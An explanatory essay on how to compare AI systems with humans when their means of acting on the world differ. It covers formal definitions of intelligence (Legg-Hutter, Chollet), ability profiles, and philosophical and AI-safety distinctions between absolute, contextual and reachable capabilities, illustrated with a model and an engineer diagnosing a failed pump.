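# Comparing the capabilities of AI systems with those of humans when their channels of action are limited

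## The problem of comparing a confined machine with a person

Researchers and governments compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people to track how fast the technology is improving and to judge what a system could do once it is in use. The comparison is fairly simple when both take the same written exam. It is harder when they cannot act on the world in the same ways, which is usually the case, because people have hands and voices while an AI system can act only through what somebody has connected it to. The result then depends on which actions each can take as well as on how well each works out what to do.

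Suppose a language model, a program that produces text, is running on a computer with no internet connection. Its only outlet is one person, the reader, who types to it and reads what appears on the screen. We compare it with an experienced water engineer, who has a body, a telephone and a bank account.

A pump fails at a village waterworks. An employee types the pressure readings and a description of the noise into an AI model, which correctly diagnoses a worn bearing within a minute and gives instructions for replacing it. The employee has never held a spanner and does not carry them out. Meanwhile, an engineer drives out, listens to the pump, suspects the motor, and spends the afternoon on it before identifying the worn bearing by evening. The engineer then phones a supplier, pays for the part and fits it, which restores the village's water.

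The model reasoned better than the person on this job, and from less evidence. One pump proves little about which of them is more intelligent, but if the same thing happened across many unrelated problems, most people would say the model is.

Whether the model or the engineer is more capable depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The model is better at diagnosing a fault from typed readings, but the engineer is better at getting the water back on.

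Power is, roughly, how far someone could bring about a wide range of outcomes if they wanted to, and the engineer has much more of it than the model. The engineer could also sell the van or sue the pump's manufacturer that same evening, while the model can only show text to one reader. Power doesn't depend on skill alone. A rich man who knows nothing about pumps couldn't find or fix the fault himself, but he could have three engineers on site by noon. The same model, unchanged, would have a great deal of power if its reader ran the national water company and did whatever it recommended.

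### Language models, scaffolds and agents

Developers make a large language model by training a program on very large amounts of text. The model works in tokens, which are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given a series of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again for the next token. Many current models also accept images or sound, and "reasoning" models produce a long stretch of working before they answer, but a plain language model still outputs only a string of tokens, which has no effect until a person reads it or a machine executes it.

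Machines often execute a model's output. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and repeated turns. Suppose the waterworks wanted the model to look up spare parts by itself. The scaffold's opening prompt would describe a search command and its format. When the model wrote a command in that format, the scaffold would pause the model, run the search, add the results to the model's input and let it continue. Clicking works similarly. The scaffold supplies a screenshot, the model outputs a position, and the scaffold moves the pointer there and clicks. For robots, some developers train models that take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce motor commands.

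Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review the actions that a model's output may now trigger, such as querying a database, changing code, navigating a website, asking a person a question or moving a laboratory instrument. They insist on distinguishing a model's capability from the reach of its connections, because the two vary independently. A model that reasons well may have no authority to act, and someone can give a weak model broad credentials.

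Once a model has a scaffold of this kind, people call the combination an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multistep tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In philosophy and economics, "agent" commonly refers more broadly to anything that takes in information and acts on it, which includes the engineer.

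An action channel is any route by which an agent's outputs can change the world, such as the text on the reader's screen or the engineer's hands. An interface is the full set of inputs an agent receives and outputs it may give in a particular test or deployment. Developers can give one model many different interfaces, and the choice affects results. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, whose designers gave a model purpose-built commands for searching, editing and testing code. The designers found that the interface materially affected performance even when the model stayed the same. A score therefore depends on both the model and the set-up in which it is used.

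### Benchmarks and human baselines

Most published evidence on how machines compare with people comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. WebArena is a benchmark of errands on working websites, scored by whether the site ends up in the right state. Zhu and Cai recount that in the original study, the best agent built on the model GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, against a human baseline of 78.24%. Later systems have scored much higher, so the gap is only of historical interest.

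Reports that compare AI systems with people often give little information about the people. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, covering tests for models that handle images as well as text. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. This is a serious gap, because a person who has ten seconds per question and a person who has an hour will produce very different scores, and either score could be reported as "human". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to state how many people took part, what field they knew if they are called experts, and what resources they had. Resources matter when comparing the engineer with the model, because an engineer with a telephone and a parts catalogue can do more than the same engineer with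 only a pencil.

### What limits an agent's action

Between working out what to do and getting it done stand a number of limits. For the model and the engineer the main ones are these:

- The form of the output. The model can describe the bearing but cannot point at it or draw a hand around it. The engineer can talk, sketch and lift.
- Speed. The model produces text faster than anyone reads, so the reader's pace is the ceiling. With a computer on the receiving end that ceiling disappears, and the engineer is the slow one.
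- Tools, which for a model might be a calculator or a program that runs code, and for the engineer a spanner or a pressure gauge.
- Network access. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a system that has the skill to browse the web and no internet connection to browse with.
- A body, without which the pump stays as it is unless somebody else touches it.
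- Money and legal standing. The engineer can own a van, sign a contract and face a lawsuit. A model generally needs a person or a company to hold the account and put a name to the order.
- The willingness of others to act on what the agent tells them. The reader may doubt the diagnosis, or simply go to lunch. The engineer depends on other people too (the supplier has to pick up the telephone), but a trade licence and twenty years of acquaintance help. Numbers matter as well: Sharkey and colleagues count how many people a system interacts with among the things that fix its means of affecting the world.

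Relaxing one limit can relax others. A system with money can buy tools and hire people. A reader willing to act on the model's output can make up for nearly every other limit on the list, for example by phoning the supplier the model names and paying with the waterworks' card. So although "text only" exactly describes the form of the model's output, it is a poor guide to how much could follow from it.

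Everything on that list restricts the model's output. Restricted input is a separate problem, but the two are easy to confuse because either can cause the same failure. If the reader had left out a pressure reading, the model might well have blamed the motor too, and nobody could have concluded much about its reasoning. The engineer could hear the pump and touch the casing, while the model had a typed description of a noise. Sending the model a recording would widen its input without giving it any new way to act. Giving it a command that orders parts would do the reverse. A web browser widens both input and output, since the same software fetches pages and submits forms.

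The difference also matters when someone tests a model in one set-up and draws conclusions about another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares a bare language model with an agent built on that model and finds that they differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment, and internal processing. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether the bare model's answers predict the agent's behaviour, and early evidence suggests that they don't.

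### Two opposite errors

By late 2026 the best written work of language models included solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude, and shared millions of lines of code meant to verify it. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem.

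The history of that paper separates thinking from acting rather cleanly. In a space of finite dimension, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether, in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most for mathematical physics, every bounded linear operator maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the sequence of events. On 5 November, while working on the problem, the model read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on a more modest question. On 14 November it had the proof. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, worked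 with the model on the wording, and put the paper online with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all three, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

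Whatever software surrounded the model while it worked, the result was text, all of which could be displayed on the screen at the waterworks. Someone who dismisses the confined model as unintelligent because it cannot make a telephone call is judging its reasoning by its connections.

A list of things that AI "cannot do" can also mix a lack of means with a lack of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, recorded that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do useful robotic work, such as housework, or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. Housework requires a body, but the mathematics needed no new action channel, and that entry quickly went out of date. As late as August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude had tried the Riemann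 hypothesis and failed. Failure does count against an agent's skill when the agent has the means to act, as with the robots in the safety report, which had bodies but still coped badly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events.

The opposite error is to read a high score in a narrow setting as an ability to act in the world. The safety report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in tests before release than in practical use. It notes that AI systems could beat physicians' diagnostic accuracy in some simulated settings but lacked the consistency that a clinic needs, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task on a website. Zhu and Cai describe customer-service tasks in which a system that sometimes succeeds looks far less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeated trial. Some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk since,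 given how fast the systems change. It is still unsafe to infer real-world ability from test scores, because a test usually supplies things that the world does not, such as a clear question, complete information and someone to mark the answer.

Claude had an exact statement of the problem, and people at Anthropic were ready to read, check and publish its proof. The episode is therefore very strong evidence of mathematical ability, but hardly any evidence of what the model could have achieved among people with no interest in listening. A study cited in the safety report found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model performed together. This finding is a particular problem for judging a model that acts through a single reader.

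## What it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another

The model at the waterworks found the worn bearing within a minute, while the engineer needed until evening. Concluding from many such cases that the model is more intelligent requires some idea of what intelligence is, and researchers have not agreed on one. Those who compare machines with people mostly think of it as success at goals in many different situations, efficiency at learning new skills, or a set of separate abilities with no overall score. The choice of definition matters a great deal when one agent can act only by typing.

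### Success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists and combined them into a single definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase precisely.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent responds with an action from a fixed, finite list. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal to a cat or a simple program, but can steer either by rewarding the right behaviour. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins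 are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A cleverer player would also keep count of the results, in case the coins are biased.

The intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
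- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", which is some chosen universal computer, one that can imitate any other;
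- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of description, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter defend this as a form of Occam's razor. Many explanations will fit whatever an agent has seen so far. A sensible agent acts on the simplest, and the weighting makes this a successful strategy on average. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. A practical test could only estimate it by sampling environments.

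*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under this weighting, an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A description of the waterworks, with its pump, staff and supplier, would surely take far more than 100 bits, so the score would reflect hardly anything that makes the engineer useful. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a person would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether people would even do well compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

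On this definition, confining an agent doesn't make it less intelligent. Its score is a sum over every environment in $E$, regardless of which one the agent is in. If somebody unplugs the model's network cable, the rule $\pi$ stays the same, and so does its score.

Confinement makes intelligence harder to observe. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. Similarly, if nobody reads the screen where a system's output appears, a brilliant model and a random letter generator would get the same result, and the tester would learn nothing about either.

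### Both agents need the same interface

The formula can compare two agents only if both choose from the same list of actions and receive the same kinds of perception. If the engineer's actions included turning a spanner and the model's did not, their totals would cover different sets of environments, and subtracting one from the other would make no sense. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a person, but they have in mind "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", so their comparison would seat the engineer at a terminal with the same typed readings as the model. That is a reasonable way to compare how well the two choose, but it can't show which would get the water back on, because the engineer couldn't drive to the site or use tools.

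The choice of interface might seem unimportant, because one kind of message can stand for another. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), from which the formula grew, Hutter uses different inputs and outputs for different problems. He remarks that this is unnecessary in principle, because large enough input and output spaces are enough for every problem and the system can always translate them into whatever form it uses internally.

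Translating an agent's actions into another form relabels them without connecting them to anything that carries them out. Suppose a robot arm accepts 1,000 different commands, numbered 000 to 999. An agent that can only type can name every command with three digits, so the translation loses nothing. But the arm moves only if some machine or person reads the digits and passes the command on. Without that link, none of the 1,000 messages has any effect on the arm.

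So Hutter's remark helps a test designer, who controls both ends of the communication channel and can pick a convenient format, but not an agent in the world whose output goes to a single screen.

Even in a test, having to translate between formats makes a task harder. Hutter points out that an agent learning noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor, instead of through simple symbols for the nine squares, must also learn to see and draw. People face the same difficulty because, according to a footnote, they can only imitate a screen by drawing pictures. A person who had to answer with a coloured image, pixel by pixel, might lose a game of noughts and crosses that a child could play to a draw.

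### When the weights decide the ranking

Even with a shared interface, the formula can rank two agents either way round. Take three environments and two agents, A and B.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5625 | 0.3375 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 | 0.725 |

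With the first set of weights A comes out slightly ahead. With the weights reversed, B wins easily. Neither agent has changed in any way. (A leads only when the weight on the first environment is more than 1.2 times the other two weights combined.)

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Mathematicians usually ignore this difference, since any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing machines alters a complexity by no more than a constant number of bits. A small constant is negligible for a string that takes a million bits to describe, but it can change which agent ranks higher. In the table, the two sets of weights correspond to complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and of 3, 2 and 1 bits. A different agent leads under each set, although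 no complexity differs by more than two bits.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot run on a real computer and that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action AIXI takes, and full reward forever after any other first action. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI's score is as close to 0 as they like, while the best available score is close to 1.

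Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter himself co-authored, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already accepted that changing the universal machine can change a ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for simple machines and highly intelligent agents. The little evidence available supports this. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test by sampling random programs from a very simple universal machine. Their results stayed qualitatively the same under a range of minor modifications to that machine. They tried no other machine, and they took the outcome as a hopeful sign while admitting that it was a single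 data point.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their own proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One attempt was to find a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each imitates the others, but it failed because no such average exists.

The objection seems to me decisive only against the idea of one true scale: it leaves large and consistent differences alone.

 

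An agent C that scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 in the three environments would beat both A and B under any positive weights. This suggests a more modest definition, in which one agent is more intelligent than another over some range of environments if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. C is then more intelligent than both A and B, while A and B are unranked relative to each other. Mathematicians call such a relation a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and can leave others unranked. Hutter had allowed for this at the outset, writing that the best one could expect to find was "a partial or total order relation" on systems.

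This comparison still requires choosing a range of environments. If the range includes everything a computer could simulate, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ever beats another in this sense. Whenever two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that reproduces the events up to that point, then rewards one of them forever and the other never. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the everyday example that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's car system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

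A useful ranking has to name the tasks it covers. A strong model might match or beat the engineer on every fault that a typed report describes fully, which would settle the ranking for those faults. If the tasks also include faults that show up only as a slight change in the sound of a pump, the engineer may win some of them, even when both are played the recording. If each does better on some faults, neither is more intelligent over the wider range, and a single total would hide that.

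### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, and the system may still be unable to do anything else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a given scope of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (how much practice it gets) and the difficulty of generalising from that practice to new situations. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they did not know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

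Chollet formally separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program, a fixed record of what the system can do at that point. This distinction isn't obvious for a language model. The training procedure produced the model from text, but the model can also pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt.

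A fair comparison of how efficiently two systems learn has three conditions. First, both must be able to attempt the same range of tasks, because their learning speeds can't be compared on tasks that only one can attempt. Second, the tester should compare how efficiently they reach a level of skill that both can reach. If one never gets past beginner's chess, the tester can't compare how long the two take to become masters. Third, their prior knowledge must be comparable. For tests that include people, Chollet proposes relying only on what people seem to be born with: the knowledge that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. Such tests can't use language or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

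The model at the waterworks falls far short of the last condition. It was trained on more text than the engineer could read in many lifetimes, probably including a good deal about bearings, so its quick diagnosis is weak evidence that it learns efficiently.

Chollet's formalism also covers means of action, through fixed sets of possible inputs and outputs, such as the senses and muscles of an animal or the sensors and motors of a robot. When the scope consists of text problems, a model confined to text is at no disadvantage. If the scope is widened to include replacing bearings, the model can no longer be compared with the other agent, rather than just getting a low score, because the two no longer share a scope.

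Chollet rejects any universal scale of intelligence because people are specialists too. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well but can hardly do four-dimensional ones. Chollet therefore wants tests to use the range of tasks that matter to people, and acknowledges that this choice is human-centred. Some such choice looks unavoidable, given what happens to rankings over all computable environments.

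### Profiles of separate abilities

Psychologists faced the problem of restricted output long before language models existed. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler thought the early intelligence tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and so underrated people who were deaf or spoke another language. Wechsler added non-verbal problems and argued that a test should report a profile of performance in each area as well as an overall IQ. The modern Stanford-Binet test covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory.

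A profile suits an agent with few means of action because it can leave some scores blank. For example, a model with no hands can't take object assembly, one of Wechsler's non-verbal tests, so that score should be left blank. With a single total, the tester would have to count the missing score as zero or ignore the test. Profiles also lead to a partial ordering, since one list of scores is clearly better than another only if it is at least as high on every test.

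IQ scores can mislead when applied to machines, because they place a person relative to other people, and nothing guarantees that the abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer containing only special-purpose programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless at anything else. A person with the same scores would almost certainly be good at many other things.

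Some tests try to avoid this problem by defining difficulty mathematically. In the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, the taker continues or completes sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each question has a calculated complexity. Its results with people look sensible, and an agent that can only type is at no disadvantage. Legg and Hutter object that the test doesn't involve acting on something and seeing what happens, which made up much of the engineer's work at the pump.

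### Can a person and a machine earn the same reward?

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) examines six definitions and finds each unsatisfactory for comparing people with AI. Chen's argument against defining intelligence by reward is the most relevant here. Hunger and tiredness are separate wants, and no amount of food makes up for lost sleep, so a single number is a poor model of what people want. Human wants also keep changing, while many AI systems stop updating theirs when training ends. Even an external reward has different value to different agents, so a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly in an experiment that uses them as the reward.

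Chen adds that rewarding agents for results overrates greedy ones, which take whatever is on offer at each step, and that a tester who waits for the final outcome can't distinguish foresight from luck.

Legg and Hutter's paper already largely answers this objection. They say that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" to do the scoring. On this reading, the reward is a score the tester gives, and the tester can score a person and a program by the same rules, however either of them feels about it.

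Their measure counts total reward over the whole interaction, so the charge about greed doesn't fit it. In one of their examples, a playground slide, an agent earns a small reward each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down afterwards earns a larger reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom and scores lower than one that climbs and slides.

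Another example shows how luck can favour a less intelligent agent. A stranger lays out a row of banknotes, asks "Yes or No?" about each one, and hands it over if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, but in this case the stranger then pulls out a gun and shoots them. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, but they would do worse on average across many environments.

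Only the marshmallow example in Chen's argument still stands. A score depends on effort as well as ability, and a bored engineer at a terminal may not be trying. Pay and clear instructions help, but no experimenter can show that a person and a program were equally motivated to score well. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow gap between their scores, though it matters much less when one solves nearly every problem and the other almost none.

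Chen also leaves out confined machines, discussing only AI agents that already have senses and motor abilities like a person's. In one of Chen's thought experiments, an ordinary person controls a robot with enormous strength and speed. Together they can solve many problems that the person alone could not, but nobody would say that the person had become more intelligent. Chen counts this against defining intelligence as problem-solving. It is just as good an argument for holding the interface fixed, because a person who takes the test at the same keyboard gets the same score whether or not they have the robot.

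Chen's own proposal defines intelligence as accurate prediction combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The second part seems to make intelligence depend again on an agent's means of acting, such as a robot body, because an agent that can only type has fewer ways to benefit from accurate predictions.

### A chess engine, a crow and a company

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A trivial program that remembers which actions have brought reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Chollet reaches the same verdict by considering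 where the skill came from. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it. On a profile, the program would score very high in chess and zero in everything else. Its means of action don't explain any of these results, since someone else can move the pieces for it without making it any better or worse at chess.

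A crow, by contrast, can fly, grip and peck, but it can't type, speak or follow instructions. A tester has to convey the goal with food, and Legg and Hutter warn that it is then hard to tell whether the animal failed to solve the task or failed to understand it. The sense that a test relies on also matters, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell. The formula would apply to a crow pecking at two buttons, but the result might be a poor measure of what crows can work out. Chollet's first condition limits a comparison with people to tasks that both can attempt, which excludes most of what either normally does. A profile with separate scores for memory, counting and imitation would probably be the most informative of the three approaches, provided that nobody combined the scores into a total.

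A company fits Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent, because they place no restriction on an agent's inner workings. It takes in reports and prices, and it issues orders and payments. A large water company would have restored the village's supply before the engineer had found the fault, but its success would owe as much to vans and money as to good judgement. The objection that defining intelligence as success would make rulers the most intelligent people alive also confuses resources with intelligence. If the company could act only through a keyboard, with its staff conferring over each reply, it would lose the use of its vans but still have the advantage of many people. Chollet accepts that pooling people, or giving them outside resources, makes them more general, though only by degrees. His condition about prior knowledge is harder to apply, because a company that lacks an expert can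 literally buy the skill by quickly hiring one.

How intelligent a company is, then, depends largely on what counts as part of the agent, and the same is true of a language model with a scaffold. Adding a search tool and stored notes can make the agent more intelligent if they count as part of it, but if they count as part of the environment, the model is as intelligent as before and has a better interface. Either convention works, as long as it also applies to the engineer's telephone and parts catalogue.

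## Having a capability and having the chance to use it

An engineer whose spanner is taken away still has the skill to replace a pump's bearing but no longer has the chance to use it. The engineer can replace the bearing in one sense of "can" but not in another. Philosophers separated these two senses long ago, and people who test AI systems now need the distinction too.

### General and specific ability

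The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses two tennis players to distinguish specific from general abilities. One stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other is just as well trained but has no racquet and is miles from a court, so she has only the general ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office and it is too small for a golf course.

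Many philosophers treat a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity. John Maier instead holds that to have a general ability is to have the specific one in a certain range of circumstances. His view suggests testing for a general ability by putting the agent in those circumstances and seeing what happens.

Kadri Vihvelin draws a related line between narrow abilities, which depend only on what an agent is like inside, and wide abilities, which depend on its surroundings as well. Two exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. People don't have exact duplicates, but language models do. One copy of a model might run on a laptop in a locked room while another places orders for a water company. Their narrow abilities are identical and their wide ones are very different. (Narrow and general abilities can come apart. A feverish engineer may lack the narrow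 ability to diagnose a fault this afternoon and still have the general ability.)

A single success is weak evidence of a reliable ability. Mele (2003), in *Agents' Abilities*, distinguishes a simple ability to do something from an ability to do it intentionally, and both from a more reliable ability of the kind that goes with making promises. Anyone who has just rolled a six had the simple ability to roll one. A program that types random letters has the same simple ability to type "worn bearing", because it will very occasionally do so. The village wants the reliable kind of ability, from somebody who can promise to have the water back by Friday.

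Even a general ability depends on circumstances, but only hypothetical ones. In Kittle's main example, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot can do it to any music. Neither can do it in silence, so when no music is playing, neither has the opportunity, but their abilities still differ. Kittle concludes that "able to memorise a pack of cards" is incomplete until someone specifies which circumstances count. He calls these the ability's definitional circumstances, and an opportunity is any real situation that matches them.

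### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worked out a similar set of distinctions for AI systems. They start from affordances, a word the psychologist J. J. Gibson used for what things offer to a creature, as a trail affords walking. For Sharkey and colleagues, a system's available affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that it has in its present situation. They then define three sets of behaviour:

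- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot that sits in cold storage, with no computer running it, is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. Without a connection, a system with the skill to browse the web is capable of browsing only in the absolute sense.
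- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually make available from where it is. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It could open an online calculator, so the addition is within reach.

Sharkey and colleagues give these definitions in words. In symbols, let $C(s, A)$ be the set of tasks that system $s$ could do with affordances $A$. If $A_0$ stands for the affordances it has now, and $R$ for all the sets of affordances it could get to from there (including $A_0$ itself), then

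$$C_{\text{contextual}} = C(s, A_0), \qquad C_{\text{reachable}} = \bigcup_{A \in R} C(s, A), \qquad C_{\text{absolute}} = \bigcup_{\text{all } A} C(s, A)$$

The large $\cup$ means "everything in any of these sets". Each set contains the one before it, because each allows more choices of $A$.

The table applies the definitions to one model in three deployments. It assumes that the model can't do the sum unaided (current models can, but the example would work equally well with a longer calculation) and that the person at the screen only reads.

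| Task | Absolute capability? | In storage | Text only | Text with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to replace a bearing | Yes | Out of reach | Contextual | Contextual |
| Look up the price of a bearing online | Yes | Out of reach | Out of reach | Contextual |
| Add two six-digit numbers | Yes, with a calculator | Out of reach | Out of reach | Reachable |

The second column needs no separate entry for each deployment, since moving the model from one to another doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text may increase them a great deal while hardly changing the model's contextual capabilities, because all it can do during that training is predict the next piece of the text. Nobody would notice the increase from what the model was doing in the world.

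The line between contextual and reachable is sometimes blurry. A model with a browser has to open a page to find either a price or a calculator, but only the calculator counts as reachable. The reason seems to be that a calculator is a new tool while a price is only information, but a web page can easily be both.

The word "eventually" is a bigger problem because it sets no limit on time or cost. The engineer could save up for a crane over ten years. In an hour, the engineer could get to a hardware shop, and a model with a browser could open thousands of pages. A comparison of what two agents can reach therefore needs a deadline and a budget, and changing either may change the ranking.

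### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Capabilities also differ from propensities, which are a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. It usually refused to write offensive text but would do so after certain prompts, so its refusals were not evidence that it lacked the capability.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) deal with such cases by adapting the conditional analysis, an old idea that a person can do anything they would do if they tried. The analysis has two well-known problems. First, a good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, but was surely able to make it. Second, Keith Lehrer imagined a person with such a horror of small red sweets that he can't bring himself to reach for one. He would succeed in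 taking one if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he is able to.

Harding and Sharadin's version for models requires reliable success, which resolves the golfer case. On their account, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

A proposed substitute for trying is an output "directed at X", which doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions. To pass the test for this, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

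Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model's answer is still right, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add. If the instruction was instead to pick a random number between 50 and 60, rewording the question might well change the answer, which shouldn't happen if the model is adding.

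These examples are artificial, but the problem is common. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules largely explained its scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse when researchers wrote questions on which these rules gave wrong answers. GPT-4 likewise did well on a standard set of questions about cause and effect, but had largely memorised it.

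To evaluate a model, the tester asks it many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every answer that fails a test, chosen in advance, of whether the model was trying. If the model reliably answers the remaining questions correctly under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The number of discarded answers matters because a model that tried on only five questions in a thousand could get all five right, and that would be very little evidence of the ability.

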